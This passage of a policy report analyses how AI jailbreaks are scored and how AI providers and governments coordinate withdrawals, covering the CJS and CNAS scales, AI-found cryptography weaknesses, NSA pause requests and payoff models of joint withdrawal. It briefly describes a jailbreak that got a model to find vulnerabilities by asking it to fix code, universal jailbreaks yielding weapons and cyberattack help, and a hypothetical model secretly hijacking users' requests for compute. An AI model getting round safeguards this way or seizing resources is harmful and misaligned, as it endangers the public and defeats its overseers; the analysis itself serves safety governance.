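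Under this rule, the other three axes count only if the capability gain is above zero. A minor disagreement over whether the gain is zero or slightly above it can therefore change the final level a great deal.

Reviewers can raise the calculated level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they cannot lower it. Anthropic gives three example reasons to raise it: the jailbreak has revealed a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, the provider cannot fix the jailbreak soon, or attackers could combine it with other known jailbreaks. This rule prevents a company from overruling an embarrassing score, but the company could still choose low scores on the four axes to begin with.

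### Log4Shell, then and now

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. The flaw was in Log4j, a free component that records events in Java programs and was built into a great many products. An attacker could send a server a specially written line of text, and when Log4j recorded it, the server could fetch and run the attacker's code.

Two of Anthropic's examples imagine someone in December 2021 jailbreaking a model to find Log4Shell, when no other tool could. That would be a serious jailbreak, because the attacker would learn of a way into a huge number of systems before their owners did. In a third example, someone does the same with a present-day model. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the finding is rated CJS-0. The model's behaviour is essentially the same in all three examples, but the rating drops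 in the third because the tools available to everyone else have improved.

A score therefore needs a date, since a jailbreak rated high in March may be rated zero in September because a competitor has released a better model, even if the provider has done nothing. The lower score may fairly describe the remaining risk, but it also means a provider can improve its score by waiting.

The example also shows why testing is difficult. A researcher who wants to demonstrate a jailbreak safely will often choose a publicly known flaw. If the scorer looks only at the model's output, the capability gain is then zero almost by definition. A fairer score would require testing on real but unpublished flaws, as Mowshowitz suggested for Fable 5.

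### Scoring the Amazon finding

The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities by asking it to fix code rather than review it. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published a CJS score for the finding. The table applies the draft scale to the public evidence.

| Axis | Likely score | Reason | What is disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, on Anthropic's evidence | Less capable models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit | Almost everything: Sacks spoke of a working cyber weapon, and the test code was too easy to show what Fable 5 could do on harder code |
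| Breadth | Fairly low, but above zero | It worked on a number of flaws, all in code that the researchers supplied | Whether it worked for other offensive tasks; officials had also heard of jailbreaks from several other companies |
| Ease of weaponization | Middling | The request took little skill, but the researchers turned the output into test scripts by hand | How much those manual steps would slow an attacker |
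| Discoverability | Low or high, depending on how one reads the rule | Amazon reported it privately, but many people might think of asking a model to fix code | Which of these facts should count |

If Anthropic is right about the first row, the finding is CJS-0 and the other rows don't matter. If officials could show even a slight gain, the technique's simplicity would count against the model. The discoverability score would also have risen on June 12, when Anthropic publicly outlined the technique.

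Officials could then have argued for raising the level because Anthropic had no quick fix. Repairing code is one of Fable 5's main uses, and Anthropic needed until the end of June to block the technique. It is unclear whether a reviewer could use this argument to raise the level of a finding whose scoring had already stopped at zero.

The scale would have narrowed the June dispute without settling it. Both sides could have tested the remaining question, which was whether Fable 5 had given the researchers anything they could not have got from another model. On June 12 nobody had published an answer, and the draft has no rule for missing evidence. An honest scorer that evening might have given the capability gain as a range, perhaps even from 0 to 4, which would have been too wide to help choose between a shutdown and a routine fix.

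### The CNAS proposal

CNAS published its own proposal on June 26, four days before Anthropic first outlined its criteria. The proposal focuses on what the government should do. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency would meet providers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. The two agencies would also run a permanent process for handling new jailbreaks. They would receive each report, reproduce the attack and variants of it, test it on other companies' models, assess its severity, inform the rest of the government and decide when it was safe to tell the public.

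CNAS proposes its own four axes for assessing severity. Unlike Anthropic's, they apply to every kind of harm, including chemical and biological weapons, but CNAS does not turn them into a number.

| CNAS axis | Range | Closest CJS axis | The Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universality | One prompt; many in one field; many across several fields | Breadth | At most, many prompts in one field |
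| Depth | One exchange; a longer conversation; long tasks in which the model works as an agent | None | Probably shallow, since people did some of the steps by hand |
| Unlocks | Minor or already available abilities; severe harms otherwise out of reach | Capability gain | Disputed, as above |
| Diffusion | One expert team; groups that share methods; a published technique; a published prompt | Discoverability | One team at first, then an outline of the technique in public |

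Depth, meaning how much work a jailbreak lasts through, is a useful addition. A jailbreak that lasts through hours of independent work could let the model carry out much of an attack itself, as Claude did for the spies of September 2025, while one that works for a single answer leaves the rest to the attacker. The jailbreak AISI developed for Fable 5 had reached these longer tasks within days, so it was probably more serious than Amazon's by this measure. Anthropic's draft would account for depth only indirectly, for instance through ease of weaponization.

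CNAS wants the response to match the severity. The mildest option is to fix the one jailbreak. Stronger options are to change the safeguards more widely, limit access to people with a verified identity, or end public access altogether. The government can also protect likely targets, for example by helping to secure systems the unlocked ability threatens. CNAS does not specify which severity calls for which response, so officials and a provider could rate a jailbreak the same on all four axes and still disagree about what to do.

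Limiting access to verified users would have been a middle course in June, but Anthropic had verified too few of Fable 5's users. OpenAI and Anthropic now have many more approved users on file, so such a limit could take effect within hours, but it still wouldn't check those users' authorisation or intent.

### When other companies' models are jailbroken too

Capability gain depends on what else an attacker can use, including other companies' models whose safeguards have failed. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, reports how much it would cost to jailbreak four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, but five days after FAR.AI published the results, its chief executive, Adam Gleave, co-wrote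 an essay mentioning a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

Suppose two companies have equally capable models and someone jailbreaks both. Each company can argue that its jailbreak adds nothing, because attackers could use the other company's model. Both jailbreaks then score zero and neither company hurries to fix its own, although together they have given attackers a capability that no properly protected model would.

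Anthropic's June outline counted "other, weaker AI models" among existing tools, and its later draft refers to publicly deployed resources. Neither makes clear whether a model counts if it gives the answer only after being jailbroken itself. The right choice seems to depend on the decision, so a single score for capability gain cannot be used both for withdrawing a model and for fixing safeguards. Jailbroken competitors should count when deciding whether to withdraw one model, because attackers will switch to them and the withdrawal will achieve little. They should not count when deciding whether a company should fix its safeguards, since the least careful company would then set the standard for all the others.

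Testing each attack on many models, as CNAS proposes, would at least show when several companies have the same problem. Officials could then ask them all to fix it at once. A single company can't easily coordinate this, because it has no authority over its competitors and may not know which jailbreaks work on their models.

### Who should do the scoring

A provider knows its own model best but also has the most to lose from a high severity score. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that companies have a reason to play down successful jailbreaks because they like to advertise how well their models withstand attack. In Gleave's experience at FAR.AI, which tests models for many leading developers before release, the companies listen but dispute the severity and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards. In October 2025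 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the MATS research programme, emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale and want other companies to join in. They also want every developer to publish its scoring rules in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them. A researcher who disagreed with a score could appeal to an independent expert. The company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include such cases in published statistics.

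In the longer run they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, score them and tell all the affected companies at the same time. Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July a coalition of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to that centre, but it depends on companies choosing to respond. FAR.AI does this kind of testing, so Gleave may have a professional interest in more of it, but the conflict of interest the essay describes is still real.

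Other parties also have an interest in the score. Researchers gain reputation, and sometimes money, when their findings are rated severe. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. Officials who have already shut down a model will want a score that justifies their decision. An independent scorer would need the right to see each side's evidence, including the prompts, and to repeat the tests.

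Researchers also need to be free to report what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes for biological and similar risks because participants must sign confidentiality agreements that could stop them from warning another company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 doesn't pay, but it requires no such agreement. Anyone can submit a finding, tell other affected companies and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

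### What software security learned from scoring

Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber argues that CVSS gave the industry a common language but that organisations relied on it too much. A CVSS base score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether attackers can reach the affected system and how important that system is. For years US agencies used these scores to set deadlines for repairs, but they have now moved to SSVC, a decision method that takes such circumstances into account.

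The CJS axes have similar gaps. They don't measure whether attackers are already using a jailbreak or how many people can use the model. A jailbreak matters far more in a product open to the public than in one limited to 200 vetted organisations. Resilient Cyber adds that the same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent with access to a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. Reviewers could use their power to raise a score in such cases, but two reviewers might use it very differently.

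Resilient Cyber argues that an established industry body would be a better owner for the scale, since a scale controlled by the companies it grades will lack credibility. It suggests the security organisation OWASP, which was already developing AIVSS, a scoring system for AI flaws. The article's author is a founding member of that project, as are representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NIST and the National Security Agency. Giving OWASP the scale would bring in more outsiders, but companies would still have a large say.

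### From a score to a government's decision

Neither scale would bind a government. The Commerce Department issued its June order under existing export rules, which did not require it to measure the jailbreak first. CNAS accepts that its process "would not make decisions for the government" and hopes only to inform those decisions. Congress could require a minimum score before officials may order a withdrawal. But everyone involved would then have a reason to argue for a score above or below that threshold, and there might not be time for the tests in an urgent case. Anthropic took more than two weeks to publish its comparison with other models.

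A score also measures only the danger, not what would be lost by withdrawing the model, so the same CJS level could justify a shutdown in one case and not in another. Anthropic has made a firm promise only for the most severe jailbreaks, saying that it would start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity. Its example was a jailbreak that attackers were already using to devastate power grids or banks, and by then the attackers would have done a great deal of harm. The harder decisions concern jailbreaks that have not yet hurt anyone, as in June.

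In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system, also modelled on CVSS. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. OpenAI is not among the partners Anthropic named for its draft, so the Forum could get the two largest rivals to use the same scale. But the system is still a proposal, and the companies whose models it would grade are members of the Forum.

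## The cryptography findings of December 2026 and the lack of a joint procedure

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published the same statement about a dangerous capability (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, the companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had told the US government first and restricted access to the findings. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

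Encryption relies on mathematical problems that would take an attacker too long to solve. A weakness lets an attacker solve one with less work than experts thought necessary. The companies did not name the affected algorithms and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they intended.

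*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

### The request for a pause

The companies did not mention a pause in their statement, but the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, had reportedly asked both to halt their cryptography research. The agency wanted any further work to go to a small team that coordinated closely with it, according to a New York Times report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

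Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, added that Google had paused too. Its sources said Anthropic had been holding back since October and Google's research had almost stopped in November. VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies had complied. The evidence for the request is therefore stronger than the evidence for how each company responded.

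The NSA has also sent AI companies proposed rules. People doing sensitive cryptographic work would need US security clearances, the agency would see significant findings first, and companies would limit what commercial users could do. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

The two companies acted alike partly because the government had been talking privately with both of them since the summer. At least three companies told officials that their progress was unexpectedly fast, so officials could see a common problem that each company knew only in part.

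The government had months to prepare, but its public warning was confusing. On December 2, the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. But in its own notice that day, the NSA described the discoveries as "a significant threat" to systems that keep sensitive information secret, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The NSA may have been thinking mainly of national security systems, whose secrets must stay safe for decades. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the companies and the administration then coordinated their December 5 statements to calm people.

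### Goldwasser's case against slowing research

The day before the joint statement, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor and Turing Award winner, published *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), which argues against slowing the research. She supports closer coordination with security agencies and careful disclosure, because defenders need time to repair systems. But she distinguishes delaying the publication of a discovery from delaying the discovery itself. People trust a cryptographic system because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. If American companies stop trying, they may not learn about a weakness until someone else uses it. She also argues that a country or a few companies cannot keep mathematics to themselves.

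Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, reached a similar conclusion and told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not.

One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right and apply to cryptography, the pause has used up most of the lead.

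But intelligence officials also feared that China might steal the American findings. A pause reduces the risk of theft because it leaves fewer findings to steal, but it does not stop a Chinese company from making the same discovery independently. Whether pausing was wise depends largely on whether theft or independent discovery is more likely, which depends in turn on how well the American companies protect their research. Both companies say they have tightened security around their most capable models.

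The companies cited Goldwasser's argument with approval in their joint statement, which suggests some unease about the pause. OpenAI's Sam Altman was more accommodating on a podcast released the next day, saying the government was right to decide how companies do such sensitive work.

### Why acting together was easier here

Very few companies had models that could make these discoveries, so officials needed to reach agreement only with them. The findings were also similar enough for Anthropic and OpenAI to describe them in the same words, and neither company could easily dismiss the danger as a fault in the other's product.

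Above all, the models were unreleased and no customer had built anything on them, so the companies lost some research time and scientific credit by holding back the findings, but no sales. Anthropic had published less dangerous results on its own in July. Its *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes attacks that Claude Mythos Preview helped researchers find on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and on a shortened version of the common cipher AES. None of the attacks affected systems in use, so Anthropic could publish them without consulting a competitor.

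The new safeguards go a little further, because they also cover models that customers already use. They probably cost the companies little revenue, since few customers pay for a model to attack standard ciphers. Academic cryptographers do, however, and they may lose useful help. Checking authorisation cannot solve this problem. A bank can permit a tester to attack its network, but nobody owns a public cipher, and anyone may study it. A provider that wants to let cryptographers through has to rely on who they are and what it thinks they intend.

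The ability to find software flaws is much harder to withdraw jointly. Programmers and security teams use it every day, several providers sell it, and anyone can download open-weight models that have some of it. A provider that withdraws it can expect its customers to look for it elsewhere.

### What a lone withdrawal costs

O'Brien and colleagues describe several reasons why a provider might keep a dangerous model running. The provider could lose revenue while the model is offline, and some customers might never return. Customers' products might fail, which would damage the provider's reputation. If the provider's contracts don't let it withdraw the model, customers might sue. A less careful competitor could also take its customers.

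To illustrate these incentives, suppose providers A and B sell equally good models, and attackers have started using a capability that both models share. Each provider can keep offering the capability or withdraw it. The table gives invented figures in millions of dollars a year. The last two columns assume that each provider bears 10% of the total damage through lawsuits and lost reputation.

| Decision | A's profit | B's profit | Damage from attacks | A's result after damage costs | B's result after damage costs |
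|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep it | 100 | 100 | 200 | 80 | 80 |
| Only A withdraws it | 60 | 130 | 190 | 41 | 111 |
| Only B withdraws it | 130 | 60 | 190 | 111 | 41 |
| Both withdraw it | 90 | 90 | 40 | 86 | 86 |

If only A withdraws, many of its customers and nearly all the attackers move to B, so the damage falls by just 10. If both withdraw, customers have less reason to leave either provider, and attackers have to use weaker tools.

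Both providers do better if they withdraw together (86 each) than if neither does (80 each). But A does better by keeping the capability whatever B does. If B keeps it, A gets 80 by keeping it too and 41 by withdrawing. If B withdraws, A gets 111 by keeping it and 86 by withdrawing. B faces the same choice, so in this prisoner's dilemma both keep the capability and get 80 each instead of 86.

The result depends on how much of the damage the providers pay for. If each pays a share *s*, then

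provider's result = profit − *s* × damage

Once B has withdrawn, A also prefers to withdraw if 90 − 40*s* is greater than 130 − 190*s*, which is true when *s* is above about 27%. Above that level, a joint withdrawal holds without any punishment, because neither provider gains by breaking it. But A prefers to withdraw while B carries on only if 60 − 190*s* is greater than 100 − 200*s*. That requires *s* to be above 400%, so A would have to pay for more than four times the damage. In this example, higher liability can sustain a joint withdrawal, but no realistic amount makes either provider willing to withdraw first.

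The table leaves out what honest users lose and includes only two providers, whereas a real attacker may have a dozen models to choose from. If a third provider had an equally good model, the damage would stay high even if A and B both withdrew. O'Brien and colleagues raise the same worry about open models, which may catch up and make a withdrawal less useful over time.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that this problem exists throughout the industry. Everyone benefits when a company prepares for failures, but the company pays most of the cost. Companies also prefer to keep their plans vague, because a published promise to withdraw a model under certain conditions weakens their position with regulators and competitors. Their safety policies therefore contain detailed rules for testing a model before release but little about how companies should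 respond together if a released model turns out to be dangerous.

Uncertainty makes cooperation harder still. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to pool enough money to avert an imaginary climate catastrophe. When they did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and wanted to succeed. AI companies have no agreed danger level either, because the severity scales for jailbreaks are still drafts.

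Some existing commitments may encourage companies to be less careful. Mengesha notes that Anthropic allows itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. The table shows why a company would want this option, since safeguards that drive customers to a less careful competitor may protect nobody. But each company that lowers its safeguards gives the next one a reason to do the same.

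### What existing arrangements can compel

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that later proposed a severity scale, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A warning could save a competitor days of investigation, but each member still decides how to respond, and the Forum has no power to take a model off the market.

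The US executive order of June 2, 2026, provides for a clearinghouse, a central point for exchanging information. The order's process for testing new models is voluntary, so officials had to use export controls against Fable 5.

Six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

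| Arrangement | What it offers | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Members exchange information about threats and dangerous capabilities | No withdrawal |
| Clearinghouse under the June 2 executive order | A central point for exchanging information | No withdrawal under the order's voluntary process |
| Paris Call | Signatories promise alerts about serious incidents | No withdrawal; it has no common danger level that would trigger one |
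| NSA requests | Officials ask companies to pause research or hold back a model | Unclear in law, though companies have reason to comply |
| Export control letter | The Commerce Department requires a licence to provide a model to foreigners | A company that disobeys risks civil and criminal penalties |

Companies have also cooperated without a formal body. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's public models that summer to find problems their own tests might have missed. In August 2026, both companies joined Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 others in an open letter calling for "collective action", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The letter urged organisations to secure their systems before attackers got better tools,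 but it was not an agreement to restrict those tools.

Informal pressure from the government may matter more than any of these promises. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares its scrutiny to "a secret regulatory regime". If this is accurate, companies already comply with decisions that no published rule requires. Informal pressure can work quickly, as the reported pauses suggest, but outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat competitors alike. A company that believes its competitor was treated more leniently has less reason to comply next time.

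### Whether providers share the names of banned users

A provider could try to ban attackers instead of withdrawing a capability. Bans work poorly if attackers can quickly open an account with a competitor, so providers might want to share a list of banned users.

AI companies share some information about attackers. When Anthropic investigated the distillation campaigns, other companies told it they had seen the same actors. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has publicly described a shared list of banned customers. It is also unclear how often companies exchange names rather than technical traces such as IP addresses.

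A list of names would miss many attackers anyway. People who open fraudulent accounts invent names, and a company can't use an app's hashed label to identify the same user in a different app. Identity documents would make matching easier. The verification firm Persona works for both Anthropic and OpenAI, so in principle it could recognise someone whom one of them had banned. But people gave Persona their documents to open one account, and many would object if it used them to keep an industry-wide record. Systems like the personhood credentials described by Adler and colleagues would prevent this matching by design, because each service sees a different pseudonym for the same person.

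European privacy law allows some sharing of this kind. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) recognises preventing fraud as a possible legitimate interest in using personal data. A company relying on that ground must show that the sharing is necessary and that the person's rights do not outweigh its interest. The GDPR also restricts using data for a new purpose, places tighter limits on data about criminal offences, and gives people rights against some fully automated decisions. Sharing evidence about a confirmed attack would be much easier to defend than circulating the names of everyone a classifier flagged.

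In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from antitrust claims when they exchange technical signs of an attack for security purposes. They must first remove any personal information they know is not directly related to the threat. Congress let the law lapse in autumn 2025 and then revived it temporarily, so companies cannot count on long-term protection.

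Competition law makes a joint ban riskier than sharing facts. Competitors who agree not to serve a particular customer may be organising an illegal boycott. But in 1925 the US Supreme Court allowed cement manufacturers to share information about building contractors who were ordering more cement than their contracts entitled them to. The court accepted that the manufacturers were protecting themselves against fraud and found no agreement on prices or output. By analogy, AI providers would face less legal risk if they shared evidence of an attack and each decided separately whether to close the account.

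Separate decisions also limit the harm from a mistaken ban. Suppose five providers each wrongly ban 1 in 1,000 honest customers a year. Someone banned by one provider can normally still use the other four. If all five automatically enforced each other's bans, about 5 in 1,000 honest people who used all five would lose access to all of them each year. A security researcher among them could no longer do much of their work and might not know which company had made the mistake.

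A shared list also would not help with someone no provider has caught yet, and the thief with the stolen code might be a new customer to every provider.

### Response plans and coordinated pauses

Mengesha proposes that companies and governments tell each other in advance what they would do in an emergency. A public authority would run a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write the scenarios, and AI developers, cloud companies, operators of essential services and government agencies would file plans for each one. A plan would specify what triggers a response, what the organisation would do, and what resources it has set aside. For example, a provider might promise to limit a capability to verified users within six hours if outside testers confirmed that a jailbreak had exposed it to everyone.

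The registry's staff would compare the plans and look for gaps. They might find that two providers each expected the other to supply hospitals with a fallback, or that a cloud company had no way to carry out a provider's shutdown at night. The organisations would also practise their responses together. Confidential details could stay with those who needed them.

The payoff table shows when such a registry would be enough. If providers pay for more than about 27% of the damage, each is willing to withdraw as long as the other does, so they mainly need reliable information about each other's plans. If they pay for only 10%, that information doesn't help much, because A can earn 25 more by keeping the capability after B has withdrawn, and so has a reason to break a promise to withdraw.

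Mengesha therefore suggests that companies could put up bonds or use insurance arrangements that they would forfeit if they failed to act. In the example, a bond of more than 25 would remove the temptation not to act. Regulators could also reward good plans with lighter treatment, public computing power or government contracts. But someone would have to decide whether the trigger had been met, and a company about to lose a large bond would have a strong reason to argue that it hadn't.

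Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, propose that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work and the other developers learn of the result. They pause related work too, while experts analyse the danger and put precautions in place. Work resumes only when the models meet agreed safety conditions. The scheme could rely on voluntary action under public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor or a law.

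The reported pauses in cryptography research somewhat resemble this proposal. At least two companies stopped or slowed similar research after officials learned what their models could do. But no published rule determines when they may resume. Reuters' sources said that the delay frustrated AI researchers and cryptographers, and the government could even classify some non-American cryptographers' own work and bar them from seeing it.

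O'Brien and colleagues imagine a developer asking its competitors for a similar restriction. In their scenario, a model secretly hijacks other users' requests to get more computing power. Its developer shuts it down, shares the details and asks all developers to keep any model trained with more than 70% as much computing power as this one off the internet until they have a test for such behaviour. The clear threshold makes the request easy to follow, but the companies it affects would be the developer's closest competitors, and they would want to check the evidence before giving up business on its word.

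### Insurance and a legal power to block

Insurance could make it less costly for an AI provider to be the first to withdraw a model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest borrowing from shipping, where owners form protection and indemnity clubs that share large losses. AI providers could pay into a similar fund, which would cover some of a member's losses when it had to make a withdrawal.

In the payoff table, A loses 39 by withdrawing alone (80 − 41), so a payment of 39 would leave it no worse off. That would be poor value on its own, because A's withdrawal reduces the damage by only 10. The fund becomes useful if it also leads B to withdraw. One way to encourage this would be to make B, which gains A's customers, pay much of the compensation for as long as it kept the capability, so that it had less reason to keep it.

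Shipping clubs work partly because few ships sink at the same time. A joint AI withdrawal would hit every member at once and could empty the fund. But members would lose less business to each other, so the fund could limit compensation to customers lost to competitors. It would also need rules against members who join just before withdrawing a model, or who release models carelessly because they expect others to pay.

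A law that let the government block a capability could solve the problem between A and B more directly. If officials ordered both to withdraw it, neither could take the other's customers by keeping it available longer. Dario Amodei called for such a power before the June order. His proposal included outside assessment and political safeguards, which the order lacked. The order also covered only one company's models, although competitors' models could reproduce the Amazon finding.

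Foreign providers and open models would still be available under American law. In the two-provider example, if B were a Chinese company, an order to A alone would barely reduce the damage. The power would help most when only American companies have the dangerous capability, as officials apparently hoped was true of the cryptography findings. Mengesha thinks a worldwide agreement with common standards is unrealistic while governments distrust each other, and proposes starting with national registries or agreements between two countries.

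### Collusion, capture and false alarms

A joint withdrawal can look like collusion, because companies that agree to stop selling something at the same time may be trying to raise prices or avoid competing rather than protect the public. Abuse is more likely if the companies decide for themselves what justifies a withdrawal, since they could declare whatever a smaller competitor does best to be a serious risk. It would be safer for an independent body to establish the facts and recommend a response, and for each company to decide separately whether to follow it. Alternatively, a law could require all of them to act, so they would not need a private agreement.

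Such a body could fall under the influence of the companies it oversees. Large companies can afford to send experts to every meeting, and they may steer the scenarios away from their own weaknesses. Mengesha adds that officials might exaggerate threats to gain more power. Rotating the panel's members would reduce both risks, though few people understand the most advanced models without having worked for the companies that make them.

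Plans may also create false confidence. Mengesha accepts that companies might file impressive promises they cannot or will not keep, and that no registry can guarantee action without enforcement, but argues that starting now with an imperfect system is better than waiting for a perfect one, because organisations need practice. A small version would need only some scenarios, a few willing companies, reviewers and regular exercises. Unlike a written promise, the exercises would at least reveal whether a company can carry out its plan.

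False alarms do more harm when all providers respond together. When Fable 5 went offline in June, its users could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 or to another company's model. If every provider withdraws the same capability, a hospital's security team may have no comparable alternative.

In the payoff table, a joint withdrawal costs the two companies 20 in profit and prevents 160 in damage if the danger is real. If honest users lose another 60, the total loss is 80, and the withdrawal is worthwhile only if the probability of real danger exceeds 80 ÷ 160, or 50%. If honest users lose 140 or more, it isn't worthwhile even when the danger is certain.

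Repeated false alarms would also make companies slower to respond. O'Brien and colleagues recommend matching the response to the evidence, so that weak warnings lead to mild measures, such as stricter filters, and only strong ones lead to a shutdown. Providers could take the mild steps together within hours and wait for independent tests before doing more.

They could also keep serving approved defenders while they investigate. OpenAI and Anthropic now each have their own list of such users, so a water company that only OpenAI has approved could keep OpenAI's model and lose Anthropic's, and a small security firm on neither list would lose both. The companies could accept each other's approvals during an emergency, but they would first have to agree on what an applicant must prove and who is responsible if an approved user turns out to be an attacker.
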